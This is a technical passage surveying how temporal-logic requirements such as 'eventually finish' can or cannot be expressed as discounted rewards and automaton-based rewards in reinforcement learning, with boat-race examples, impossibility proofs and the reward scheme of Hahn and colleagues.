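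However, $\mathsf{F}$ takes a maximum over time, so it cannot add up points. The value of $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{hit}$ becomes 1 at the first target and stays there. For the formula to include the points, the environment would have to keep the tally and supply it as a proposition *score*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula $\mathsf{F}(\textit{line} \wedge \textit{score})$ then returns the highest score at any crossing, and 0 if the boat never crosses. For single runs this is close to what the task requires, although the scaling requires an upper limit on the points. But when outcomes are random and the agent maximises the average value, finishing no longer takes priority over points. A policy that finishes half the time with a score of 0.9 averages 0.45, and beats a policy that always finishes with a score of 0.4.

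Signal temporal logic (STL) is meant for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or speed. As Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, explain, its formulas have a *robustness*, a number that measures by how much a property holds. Take "stay more than 5 metres from the rocks for the next 60 seconds". With $d(t)$ for the distance at time $t$, the usual robustness is

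$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 60} \big(d(t) - 5\big).$$

If the boat's closest distance is 7 metres, $\rho$ is 2. If it is 4 metres, $\rho$ is −1, and the negative sign means that the boat violated the requirement. This is informative for a controller, but $\rho$ depends only on the worst moment, so a boat that was 4 metres away for an instant scores the same as one that stayed there for the whole minute. Combining requirements by taking a minimum also means comparing metres with seconds or degrees, so the designer has to choose a scale for each. The temporal operators have time bounds, so "eventually" becomes "within ten minutes".

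Discounted LTL sets no fixed deadline for "eventually" but gives later success a lower value. If the boat first crosses the line at step $T$, the value of "eventually *line*" is $\gamma^T$, or 0 if the boat never crosses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy certain to cross at step 20 has a value of about 0.12, while one that crosses at step 5 with probability one half, and otherwise sinks, has a value of about 0.30. Plain $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ ranks them in the opposite order, with values of 1 and 0.5. Geometric LTL, the hybrid of rewards and temporal logic in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), also removes the unlimited wait that "eventually" allows.

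## Why discounted rewards cannot express "eventually"

Discounted LTL deliberately gives a later finish a lower value, but ordinary discounted reward does so whether or not the designer wants it to, which is why ordinary discounted reward cannot express "eventually finish". The strength of this claim depends on what "express" means, because in the weakest sense a discounted reward can express almost any task.

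### What a reward has to get right

If the designer already knows which policy the agent should follow, and that policy is deterministic and positional, a suitable reward is easy to write down. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate give a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other, so any deviation lowers the agent's total reward. In the toy boat example, the reward is −1 for circling and 0 for leaving.

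The appendix also describes exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each such set is defined by a list of permitted actions for each state, and contains every policy that takes only permitted actions. No reward of this kind can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because all three moves would have to be permitted, and then playing rock every time would be optimal too.

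Skalse and Abate call this sense of expressing a task "rather trivial". Its weakness is that the designer has to solve the task before stating it. If the lagoon had two exits, the designer would have to know which one leads to the line more often.

They prefer a stricter sense, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking must also be correct among imperfect policies. For "eventually finish", the correct ranking is by the probability of finishing.

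Alur and colleagues are less strict about the order of policies but stricter about the environment. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable function that takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and requirement $\phi$, and returns a new specification $\phi'$ such that

$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \phi') \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \phi) \quad \text{for every } P,$$

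where $\Pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the set of optimal policies. The order of the other policies doesn't matter, and the reward may favour one of several equally good policies, such as the fastest. But the transition probabilities $P$ are not among the inputs, so one reward has to work for all of them.

### Tasks beyond Markov rewards

A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot express some tasks, even when the designer knows the environment completely. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial order on such policies, and a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount factor.

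One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies. As Skalse and Abate point out, a policy that takes some actions from one optimal policy and the rest from another is itself optimal. A reward that made all four policies optimal would therefore also make it optimal to move left in one cell and up in the next. The same problem arises with two states and two actions if the task is to choose a different action in each state. Both actions would have to be optimal in both states, so choosing the same action twice would also be optimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and LTL can both induce this kind of "exclusive or" ordering, which Markov rewards cannot induce.

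"Eventually finish" can have the same problem. Suppose the boat starts in either of two bays with equal probability. From either bay it can go straight to the line or cross to the other bay. Three of the four deterministic positional policies always finish, and the fourth crosses back and forth forever. If a discounted reward made all three finishing policies optimal, crossing would be an optimal action in both bays. With discounting, a policy that takes an optimal action at every step is optimal, so crossing forever would be optimal too.

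This argument fails without discounting. A reward of 1 for finishing then gives every action in both bays a best achievable value of 1, even though a boat that crosses forever earns 0. An agent can't use these action values alone to decide which of the two actions to take.

With discounting, the same reward of 1 still ranks endless crossing last, but it ranks a direct finish above a detour. Abel and colleagues' looser criterion allows this because it only requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one. In this environment, that is enough for a designer who only wants the boat to finish.

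In a known environment, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is a linear function of the rewards,

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. "This policy must beat that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare each of them only with the policies that differ from it in one action. A linear program then finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none, in polynomial time. A variant in which the reward can take only finitely many values is NP-hard.

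They also tested how common the failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures are not limited to contrived examples, although people seldom choose their tasks at random.

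The linear program needs the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments with different transition probabilities even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will face.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it induces between policies to the sentence's meaning. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the function but not the preferences. In these terms, the problem is whether any discounted reward function means "eventually".

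Abel and Ho's survey of results is less careful. They restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, but the original proves this only for some environments. An environment with one state and two actions has no such set. Their table of goal languages also lists average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. "Differently expressive" would be more accurate because, according to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Markov rewards can induce some orderings that average reward cannot, and others that LTL cannot.

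### "Eventually" satisfies the axioms

Perhaps a sum of rewards cannot represent the goal "eventually finish". Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal has to meet for this to be true, so we can check whether "eventually finish" meets them.

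They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They prefer one policy to another if, from some step on, they always prefer the distribution over histories that it has produced so far. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though the preference may be indifference.
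- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee that each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and that the value of a distribution is its expected utility. The agent could then receive the change in $u$ at every step, but this reward might depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that putting a step $t$ in front of two histories multiply the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form

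$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The "different action in each state" task violates the fifth axiom. The action taken in one state becomes the worse choice in the other. The earlier step therefore reverses a preference, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do.

"Eventually finish" satisfies all five. Let $u(h)$ be 1 if the boat crosses the line in $h$, and 0 otherwise. A step that crosses the line has $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, because nothing afterwards matters. Any other step has $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, because the outcome is still undecided. The expected sum over the first $n$ steps is then the probability of finishing within $n$ steps.

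Suppose one policy finishes immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never finishes, while another has a 0.05 chance of finishing at each step until it does. From step 45 on, the second policy is more likely to have finished, so it is better under Bowling and colleagues' definition.

The obstacle is therefore a discount factor below 1 on the steps before the finish, not the use of a numerical signal or a sum. Bowling and colleagues let the factor vary from step to step and reach 1, whereas the usual discounted objective has a single factor below 1.

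The boat's full aim, to finish if at all possible and only then to collect points, does violate the continuity axiom. Let A be finishing with 300 points, B finishing with 100, and C circling without finishing. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If finishing has absolute priority, every gamble with some chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so no utility of this kind represents the aim, whatever the discount.

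### Runs that agree for a long time

Continuity is also defined for functions of runs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective $f$ uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

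Discounted reward has this property. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two runs $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ agree for $H$ steps, then their discounted returns $G$ satisfy

$$|G(\zeta) - G(\zeta')| \le \sum_{i=H}^{\infty}\gamma^i = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1000$, the bound is about 0.0043, while the largest possible return is 100. The same bound holds for a reward machine, because it limits how much the rewards after step $H$ can add to the return, however the machine computes them.

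"Eventually finish" is not uniformly continuous. Two boats can circle identically for a thousand steps, or a million, and still get values of 1 and 0 because one then crosses the line and the other circles forever. Uniform continuity prevents discounted rewards from expressing this objective, but Yang and colleagues prove that it also makes an objective learnable from a limited number of samples.

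No discounted return can therefore equal the truth value of "eventually finish" on every run. That alone doesn't rule out a translation, since a translation only has to make the right policies optimal. But continuity also affects which policies are optimal. Let $V_0$ be the return from finishing at once, $V_k$ the return from finishing after $k$ more circuits, and $V_\infty$ the return from circling forever. A usable reward needs $V_0 > V_\infty$. As $k$ grows, $V_k$ approaches $V_\infty$, so for large enough $k$

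$$0.9\,V_0 + 0.1\,V_\infty > V_k.$$

A 90% chance of finishing at once is then worth more than a guaranteed finish after $k$ circuits. A designer who knew $k$ could prevent this by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues' theorem concerns a designer who does not know how long finishing takes.

### The four-state proof

Their proof needs only four states. The agent starts in $s_0$ and chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and everything afterwards is up to chance. The target is $s_1$, a waiting state is $s_2$, and $s_3$ is a dead end. In the case that matters for the proof, the transitions are these:

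| From | Action | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ (target) | $p$ |
| $s_0$ | $a_1$ | $s_3$ (dead end) | $1-p$ |
| $s_0$ | $a_2$ | $s_2$ (waiting) | 1 |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ (target) | $q$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | $s_2$ (waiting) | $1-q$ |

Once the agent reaches $s_1$ or $s_3$, it stays there forever. For any $q > 0$, $a_2$ leads to the target with probability 1, and $a_1$ does so with probability $p$.

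The designer chooses the reward and the discount factor without knowing $p$ and $q$. We can assume the rewards lie between 0 and 1, since rescaling them does not change which policies are optimal. Suppose first that $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so $a_1$ always reaches the target and $a_2$ never does. Let $V_1$ be the return of the run that goes straight to the target and stays there, and $V_2$ the return of the run that waits in $s_2$ forever. A correct reward must give $V_1 \ge V_2 + \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$, since otherwise $a_2$ would be optimal.

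Now make $q$ slightly larger than 0, which turns $a_2$ into the best choice for reaching the target. Its return hardly changes. Pick a number of steps $t$ so large that $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon/4$. Any run that waits for at least $t$ steps earns at most $V_2 + \varepsilon/4$. Then pick $q$ so small that the agent almost never leaves $s_2$ within $t$ steps. The rare runs in which it does can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ each, and a small enough $q$ keeps their contribution to the average below another $\varepsilon/4$. Altogether,

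$$J(a_2) \le V_2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Finally, we lower $p$ to just below 1. The return of $a_1$ is at least $p V_1$, which is still above $V_2 + \varepsilon/2$ if $p$ is close enough to 1. The agent then maximises its reward by choosing $a_1$ and reaches the target with probability $p$, although $a_2$ would reach it with probability 1. So for any reward the designer chooses, there are values of $p$ and $q$ for which maximising reward does not maximise the probability of reaching the target.

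Alur and colleagues point out that the proof uses only the returns of two fixed runs and the limit on what later rewards can add, not the finite memory of a reward machine. The theorem therefore also holds for a reward that depends on the entire history. Such a reward can reflect that the agent has waited a million steps, but not whether it will leave $s_2$ at the next one. By the time the agent leaves, the discount has shrunk any reward for leaving to almost nothing.

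The proof relies on the rewards having an upper limit. A reward of $\gamma^{-k}$ for reaching the target at step $k$ would cancel the discount, and the expected return would equal the probability of reaching the target. This requires a step counter and ever larger rewards. A reward machine in a finite environment can have neither, because it has finitely many states and so finitely many different rewards.

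With small changes, the proof also works for safety. Suppose a boat gets a reward of −1 when it sinks, and $\gamma = 0.99$. One route has a 10% risk of sinking at the first step and is safe afterwards, for an expected discounted loss of 0.099. Another has a 0.05% risk at every step, for an expected discounted loss of 0.047. The agent chooses the second route because its expected discounted loss is smaller, even though the boat is certain to sink eventually.

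### How large the discount factor has to be

The failure occurs at quite ordinary numbers. Let finishing at step $k$ earn $\gamma^k$, and compare a 0.9 chance of finishing at step 1 (and never otherwise) with certain finishing at a chance of $q$ per step. The gamble is worth $0.9\gamma$ and the certain finish is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k (1-q)^{k-1} q = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}.$$

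| Discount factor | Chance per step $q$ | Value of the gamble | Value of the certain finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.899 | 0.833 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent takes the gamble and fails to finish one time in ten. Raising the factor to 0.999 fixes this, but if the option that is certain to finish takes ten times as long, the agent gambles again.

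For a gamble that succeeds with probability $p$, the certain finish is worth more exactly when

$$\gamma > 1 - \frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the discount factor must be above 0.9942 for $q = 0.05$ and above 0.9994 for $q = 0.005$. This limit rises with the gamble's chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.999 and $q = 0.05$, a gamble with a 0.99 chance of success has a higher value than the certain finish. Choosing that gamble lowers the chance of finishing by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain finish with a 0.001 chance per step has a value of 0.090, while a gamble that succeeds one time in ten has a value of 0.099.

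A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at every step that the run ends and earns nothing more. Alur and colleagues use this equivalence to replace discount factors that vary between states with a single one, by adding a chance of jumping to a dead end. The 0.832 in the table is therefore the probability that the boat finishes before breaking down, if it has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. If the real boat is that unreliable, the agent is right to gamble, because 0.891 is better than 0.832. "Eventually finish", however, assumes that the boat has as much time as it needs.

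### A bonus for finishing

Matters get worse when the agent can also earn points without finishing. Suppose the toy boat can cross the line directly from the lagoon, which ends the race and earns a bonus $B$. Until then it earns $r$ for each step of circling. If it circles for $k$ steps and then finishes, its return is

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k B = (1-\gamma^k)\,\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k B.$$

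This is a weighted average of $r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of circling forever, and $B$, the value of finishing at once. As $k$ increases, the weight moves from $B$ to $r/(1-\gamma)$. The best plan is to finish at once if $B$ is larger and never to finish if $B$ is smaller, so no bonus makes "circle for a while, then finish" the only optimal plan.

With $r = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 30. Most people who want both points and a finish would be happy with a boat that circles for 100 steps and then crosses the line. Even without a bonus, this plan earns within 0.001 of what circling forever earns. But if the bonus for finishing is 29, the agent never finishes, and if it is 31, the agent finishes immediately and collects no points.

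The all-or-nothing result depends on $r$ being constant. If the target reward $r_k$ shrinks each time, the agent compares one more step of circling, worth $r_k + \gamma B$, with finishing now, worth $B$. It does best to circle while $r_k$ is above $(1-\gamma)B$ and then finish. A designer can arrange this with a reward machine that stops rewarding targets after a hundred circuits, but that changes the scoring rules and in effect sets a time limit on the circling.

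If crossing the line succeeds only with chance $q$ per attempt, and the boat earns nothing while it tries, the bonus has to be larger:

$$B > \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r}{\gamma q}.$$

A larger discount factor makes the agent more patient about finishing late, which lowers the second term slightly. But it also makes the agent value future targets more, which raises the first term without limit. With $r = 3$ and $q = 0.05$, the bonus has to exceed about 97 at a discount factor of 0.9, 361 at 0.99 and 3,060 at 0.999. So raising the discount factor, which helped against the gamble, makes the circling harder to prevent.

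Designers often add shaping rewards instead, and these can create loops of their own. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner preparing for a marathon who gets a reward for every improvement on the previous day's time. The best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again, unless slipping back costs something. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are safe if they are differences of a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each state:

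$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an infinite run, the discounted sum of these shaping rewards is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by looping to collect them. For the same reason, they leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so an agent that preferred a quick gamble to a certain but late finish still does.

### A charge for every step

Instead of rewarding the finish, the designer can charge the agent $c$ for every step until it finishes. This seems closer to "eventually", since an agent that never finishes never stops paying. But with discounting, the total for finishing at step $T$ is

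$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a finishing bonus of $c/(1-\gamma)$. The step charge is therefore equivalent to a finishing bonus and has the same weaknesses.

A per-step penalty also has a side effect if a run can end in failure. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the race also ends if the boat hits the rocks and sinks. A boat that tries to finish, with a 0.05 chance of crossing the line at each step, receives an average discounted penalty of 16.8. A boat that steers onto the rocks at the first step receives a penalty of 1. The agent learns to sink the boat as fast as possible, because sinking stops the penalties just as finishing does.

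A penalty for sinking can prevent this, but its size again depends on the unknown probabilities. It must be above 16 if the chance of crossing is 0.05 per step, and above about 67 if the chance is 0.005. A penalty of 100 is enough in every case, because a penalty of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 100. The designer gets the same effect by continuing the per-step penalty after the boat has sunk. Sinking is then exactly as bad as never finishing, as "eventually finish" requires. The agent still prefers the gamble, however, because the 0.9 chance of finishing at once now has a value of −10.9, while the certain finish at 0.05 per step has a value of −16.8.

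Without discounting, a penalty of $c$ per step works better, because any policy that might never finish has an infinite expected total penalty. If some policy in a finite MDP finishes with probability 1, at least one such policy has a finite expected total, so minimizing the total yields a policy that is certain to finish. But if no policy is certain to finish, as in the race where the best chance of avoiding the rocks is 0.875, every policy has an infinite expected total, and the totals no longer rank them. The expected long-run average penalty per step still can, because it equals $c$ times the probability of never finishing.

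## Turning an automaton into rewards an ordinary learner can use

A designer can give a bonus or stop a penalty when a boat finishes, but not if the boat has to cross the line infinitely often, because then there is no last step. The usual way to train an agent on a temporal requirement is to have a program translate the formula into an automaton, then base rewards on the automaton's accepting transitions. The agent learns in the product MDP, where an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The hard part is choosing rewards for which that policy is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

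### Where a run settles

As in the toy race, a run settles in some end component with probability 1, and that component determines whether the run satisfies the requirement. To see why, consider the set of state-action pairs of the product that a run uses infinitely often. If one of these pairs leads to some state with probability 0.01, say, the chance of missing that state $n$ times in a row is $0.99^n$, which tends to 0, so with probability 1 the run also enters that state infinitely often. No random outcome therefore leads out of the set. The run keeps returning to every state in the set, so it gets from each one to every other, and the set is an end component.

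By the same argument, a run that settles in an end component takes every transition in it infinitely often, with probability 1. The automaton then accepts the run if and only if at least one of those transitions is accepting.

An agent inside an accepting end component can satisfy the requirement with probability 1 by choosing at random among the actions that keep it there. The highest probability of satisfying the requirement therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Someone who knows the MDP can find these components with a graph search and then solve a reachability problem. A learner can't do this reliably, because what looks like an end component may have a rare transition out of it that a thousand tries don't reveal.

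### Guesses that cannot depend on the future

The nondeterministic Büchi automaton for $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{lagoon}$ has a waiting state, where any label is allowed, and a checking state, where every step in the lagoon is accepting and any step outside it leads to a dead end. In the product, the jump from waiting to checking becomes an extra action, which the agent should take once the boat is in the lagoon for good.

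Automata of this kind are called *limit-deterministic*. All their accepting transitions come after the jump, when no choices remain. Every omega-regular requirement has a limit-deterministic automaton. But an automaton accepts a run if any sequence of guesses succeeds, including guesses that depend on what happens later, while an agent must guess knowing only the past.

Suppose the boat must pass a red buoy infinitely often or a green buoy infinitely often, and the automaton requires the agent to guess which colour before the boat sets off. This automaton is limit-deterministic and accepts exactly the right runs. Suppose also that the current carries the boat, with equal probability, into a bay where it keeps passing a red buoy or a bay where it keeps passing a green one. Every run satisfies the requirement, but the agent guesses correctly only half the time. This route therefore has a value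 of 0.5 in the product, so the agent would prefer another route whose true probability of success is 0.6.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton *good for MDPs* if, for every finite MDP, the best probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the requirement in the original MDP. The probability in the product can never be higher, because any run whose guesses succeed satisfies the requirement. Deterministic automata are good for MDPs, and so are suitably built limit-deterministic ones, in which the agent can wait until it knows the bay. Hahn and colleagues also show that standard techniques for merging automaton states preserve the property, and that automata outside the limit-deterministic class can make learning considerably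 easier.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

The first attempt at model-free learning (learning without estimating the transition probabilities) avoided guesses. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used deterministic Rabin automata, which exist for every LTL formula. Such an automaton has one or more pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of bad and good sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the bad set only finitely often and the good set infinitely often. Each pair has its own reward function:

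$$\rho_i = \begin{cases} -R_- & \text{on } B_i,\\ R_+ & \text{on } G_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that, for at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy then does so too, provided that the penalty is large enough relative to the reward and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues refuted this with two small examples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

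In the first, four cells form a square, and the agent can *rest* or *go* in each. Going moves it to the neighbour in its row with probability $p$ and to the neighbour in its column with probability $1-p$. It starts in one corner and must never enter the opposite one, labelled $b$. The other two cells carry the labels $g_0$ and $g_1$, and the agent has to end up in one of them forever:

$$\big(\mathsf{FG}\,g_0 \vee \mathsf{FG}\,g_1\big) \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b.$$

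The agent can succeed with probability 1 by going once and then resting in whichever cell it reaches, $g_0$ or $g_1$. But the automaton has a separate pair for each cell, and each reward function rewards only one of them. An agent trained on the reward for $g_0$ that lands in $g_1$ leaves again and risks entering the forbidden corner. Its probability of success is $1/(2-p)$ with one pair and $1/(1+p)$ with the other, which are both 2/3 when $p = 0.5$.

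The second example has no bad set, so the problem it shows also arises for Büchi automata with a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. One route has an accepting transition at every second step and never fails. The other may fail permanently at the start, but if it doesn't, every step is accepting. If the chance of avoiding failure is 0.9, the risky route has an average reward of 0.9 and the safe one 0.5, so the agent chooses the risky route. A discount factor close to 1 leads to the same choice. The reward favors more frequent accepting transitions, although the requirement only demands that there be infinitely many.

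### A small chance of ending the run

Hahn and colleagues solved this by letting the agent collect the reward only once. They choose a probability $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 (earlier formulas used $\zeta$ for a run). Each accepting transition ends the run with probability $1-\zeta$, in which case the agent earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the run continues. Nothing else earns a reward, and there is no discounting.

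A run with $n$ accepting transitions then receives a reward of 1 with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and a run with infinitely many receives it with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. In the second example, the safe route now has value 1 and the risky route has value 0.9.

A policy can receive reward for accepting transitions even on runs that eventually fail. Suppose every run of policy A has exactly 100 accepting transitions, so A never satisfies the requirement. Policy B satisfies it with probability 0.6 and otherwise has no accepting transitions.

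| $\zeta$ | Policy A earns | Policy B earns | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.634 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.995 | 0.394 | 0.6 | B |

The two are equal at a $\zeta$ of about 0.9909. In general, let $a$ be a positional policy's probability of satisfying the requirement, and $f$ its expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. Since $1-\zeta^k \le k(1-\zeta)$, the expected reward $p(\zeta)$ satisfies

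$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

A finite product has finitely many positional policies, so there is a smallest gap $\delta$ between the best probability of success and the next best, and a largest $f$. If $(1-\zeta)f < \delta$ for this largest $f$, the reward-maximising policy is optimal for the requirement. For policies A and B, this condition gives $\zeta > 0.994$, which is stricter than necessary.

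Every $\zeta$ works in two cases. The first is when some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, because then only such policies earn the full reward of 1. The second is when the requirement is "eventually finish", because failed runs have no accepting transitions, so the expected reward equals the probability of finishing.

Otherwise, the safe value depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know. Suppose a boat keeps racing, with a 0.001 chance after each lap that its engine breaks down for good. It is certain to break down eventually, so its probability of crossing the line infinitely often is 0, but with $\zeta = 0.99$ it earns 0.91. For the boat to rank below policy B, $\zeta$ must exceed 0.9985. If the chance of a breakdown is one in a million, $\zeta$ must exceed 0.9999985. The theorem guarantees that a safe $\zeta$ exists for each MDP, but no single value is safe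 for all of them. Shao similarly complains that it is unclear in practice how to set the parameters on which existing methods' optimality guarantees depend.

Even when every value of $\zeta$ works in theory, a low one can mislead a learner. Hahn and colleagues tested an environment with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends in a component without any, while the second has them only at the end, where they recur forever. With 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta = 0.5$, for example, a chain like the first would earn 0.999999, which a learner can hardly tell from 1. In the experiment, Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good at low values of $\zeta$, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher values it chose the second chain, and its estimate for the first reached the true value of 0 at $\zeta =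 0.9999$.

### What the impossibility result rules out

The best action values don't always identify a good policy. In a state with one accepting loop and one ordinary loop, both actions have a value of 1 under the $\zeta$ scheme, because taking the ordinary loop does harm only if the policy takes it forever. Mungojerrie, the tool Hahn and colleagues used for their experiments, therefore chooses at random among the best actions, so it keeps taking the accepting loop.

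Randomly mixing optimal positional policies preserves optimality for Büchi conditions but may not for Rabin conditions. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference in its proof. The proof covers *memoryless* translations, in which the reward depends only on the automaton's transition and on fixed parameters such as $\zeta$. The parameters may depend on the MDP, so the impossibility does not come from the designer's ignorance of the probabilities. The reward must rank policies by their probability of satisfying the requirement, and it must be *convex*, meaning that any random mixture of optimal positional policies is also optimal.

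Suppose a boat repeatedly travels from a lagoon to an east or west bay and back, and is required to use only one of the bays from some point on. A Rabin automaton that records only the boat's current place can express this requirement with two pairs, one in which east is bad and west is good, and one in which the roles are reversed. "Always east" and "always west" both satisfy the requirement with probability 1, so a correct reward must make both optimal. By convexity, choosing a bay by coin toss on each trip must then be optimal too. But a boat that does this visits both bays infinitely often with probability 1, which violates the requirement.

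Hahn and colleagues count average reward among the convex objectives, but it isn't always convex. If an agent earns 1 for staying in either of two places and 0 for moving between them, then "always go to the first place" and "always go to the second" both average 1, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss at every step averages 0.5. The conclusion still holds for average reward in the lagoon example. Each trip starts and ends in the lagoon, so if trips to the two bays take equally long and earn the same, mixing them gives the same average.

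The opposite requirement, to visit both bays infinitely often, fails for a different reason. Discounted and average reward always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and positional. If the automaton records only the current place, such a policy goes to the same bay every time. Adding one bit of memory that records which bay is due next fixes this and turns the condition into an ordinary Büchi condition.

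The theorem therefore rules out certain automata as a direct basis for rewards, but it does not rule out any omega-regular requirement. In general, there is no memoryless translation into convex rewards for Rabin automata, Streett automata (whose condition is the negation of a Rabin condition), or automata that must visit several sets infinitely often. There is one for good-for-MDPs Büchi automata and for parity automata, in which each state has a number and acceptance depends on the highest number that occurs infinitely often. Every Rabin automaton has an equivalent parity automaton, but the translation can increase the number of states by a factorial factor.

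### Earlier rewards and two discount factors

With $\zeta = 0.99$, even a boat that crosses the line on every lap has to wait 100 laps on average for its reward, and with $\zeta = 0.9999$ it waits 10,000. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, give two ways to pay sooner without changing the ranking of policies. The first pays 1 on every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. The expected total is then the expected number of accepting transitions before the end. Each of these has the same chance $1-\zeta$ of ending the run, so

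$$\Pr(\text{run ends}) = (1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}].$$

Every policy's value grows by the same factor, $1/(1-\zeta)$. With $\zeta = 0.99$, policy A now has value 63.4 and policy B has value 60, so the wrong policy still has the higher value, by the same ratio.

The second way never ends the run but gives rewards of $1, \zeta, \zeta^2, \ldots$ for successive accepting transitions. Each reward equals the probability that the run would have got that far under the first way, so the expected total is the same. Hahn and colleagues summarise the scheme as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Unlike ordinary discounting, it does not discount for the steps between rewards.

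Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already combined rewards on accepting transitions with two discount factors. An accepting transition earns a fixed reward and multiplies everything after it by $\gamma_B$. Any other transition earns nothing and multiplies what follows by $\gamma$. For this to be correct, $\gamma$ must approach 1 much faster than $\gamma_B$:

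$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0 \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

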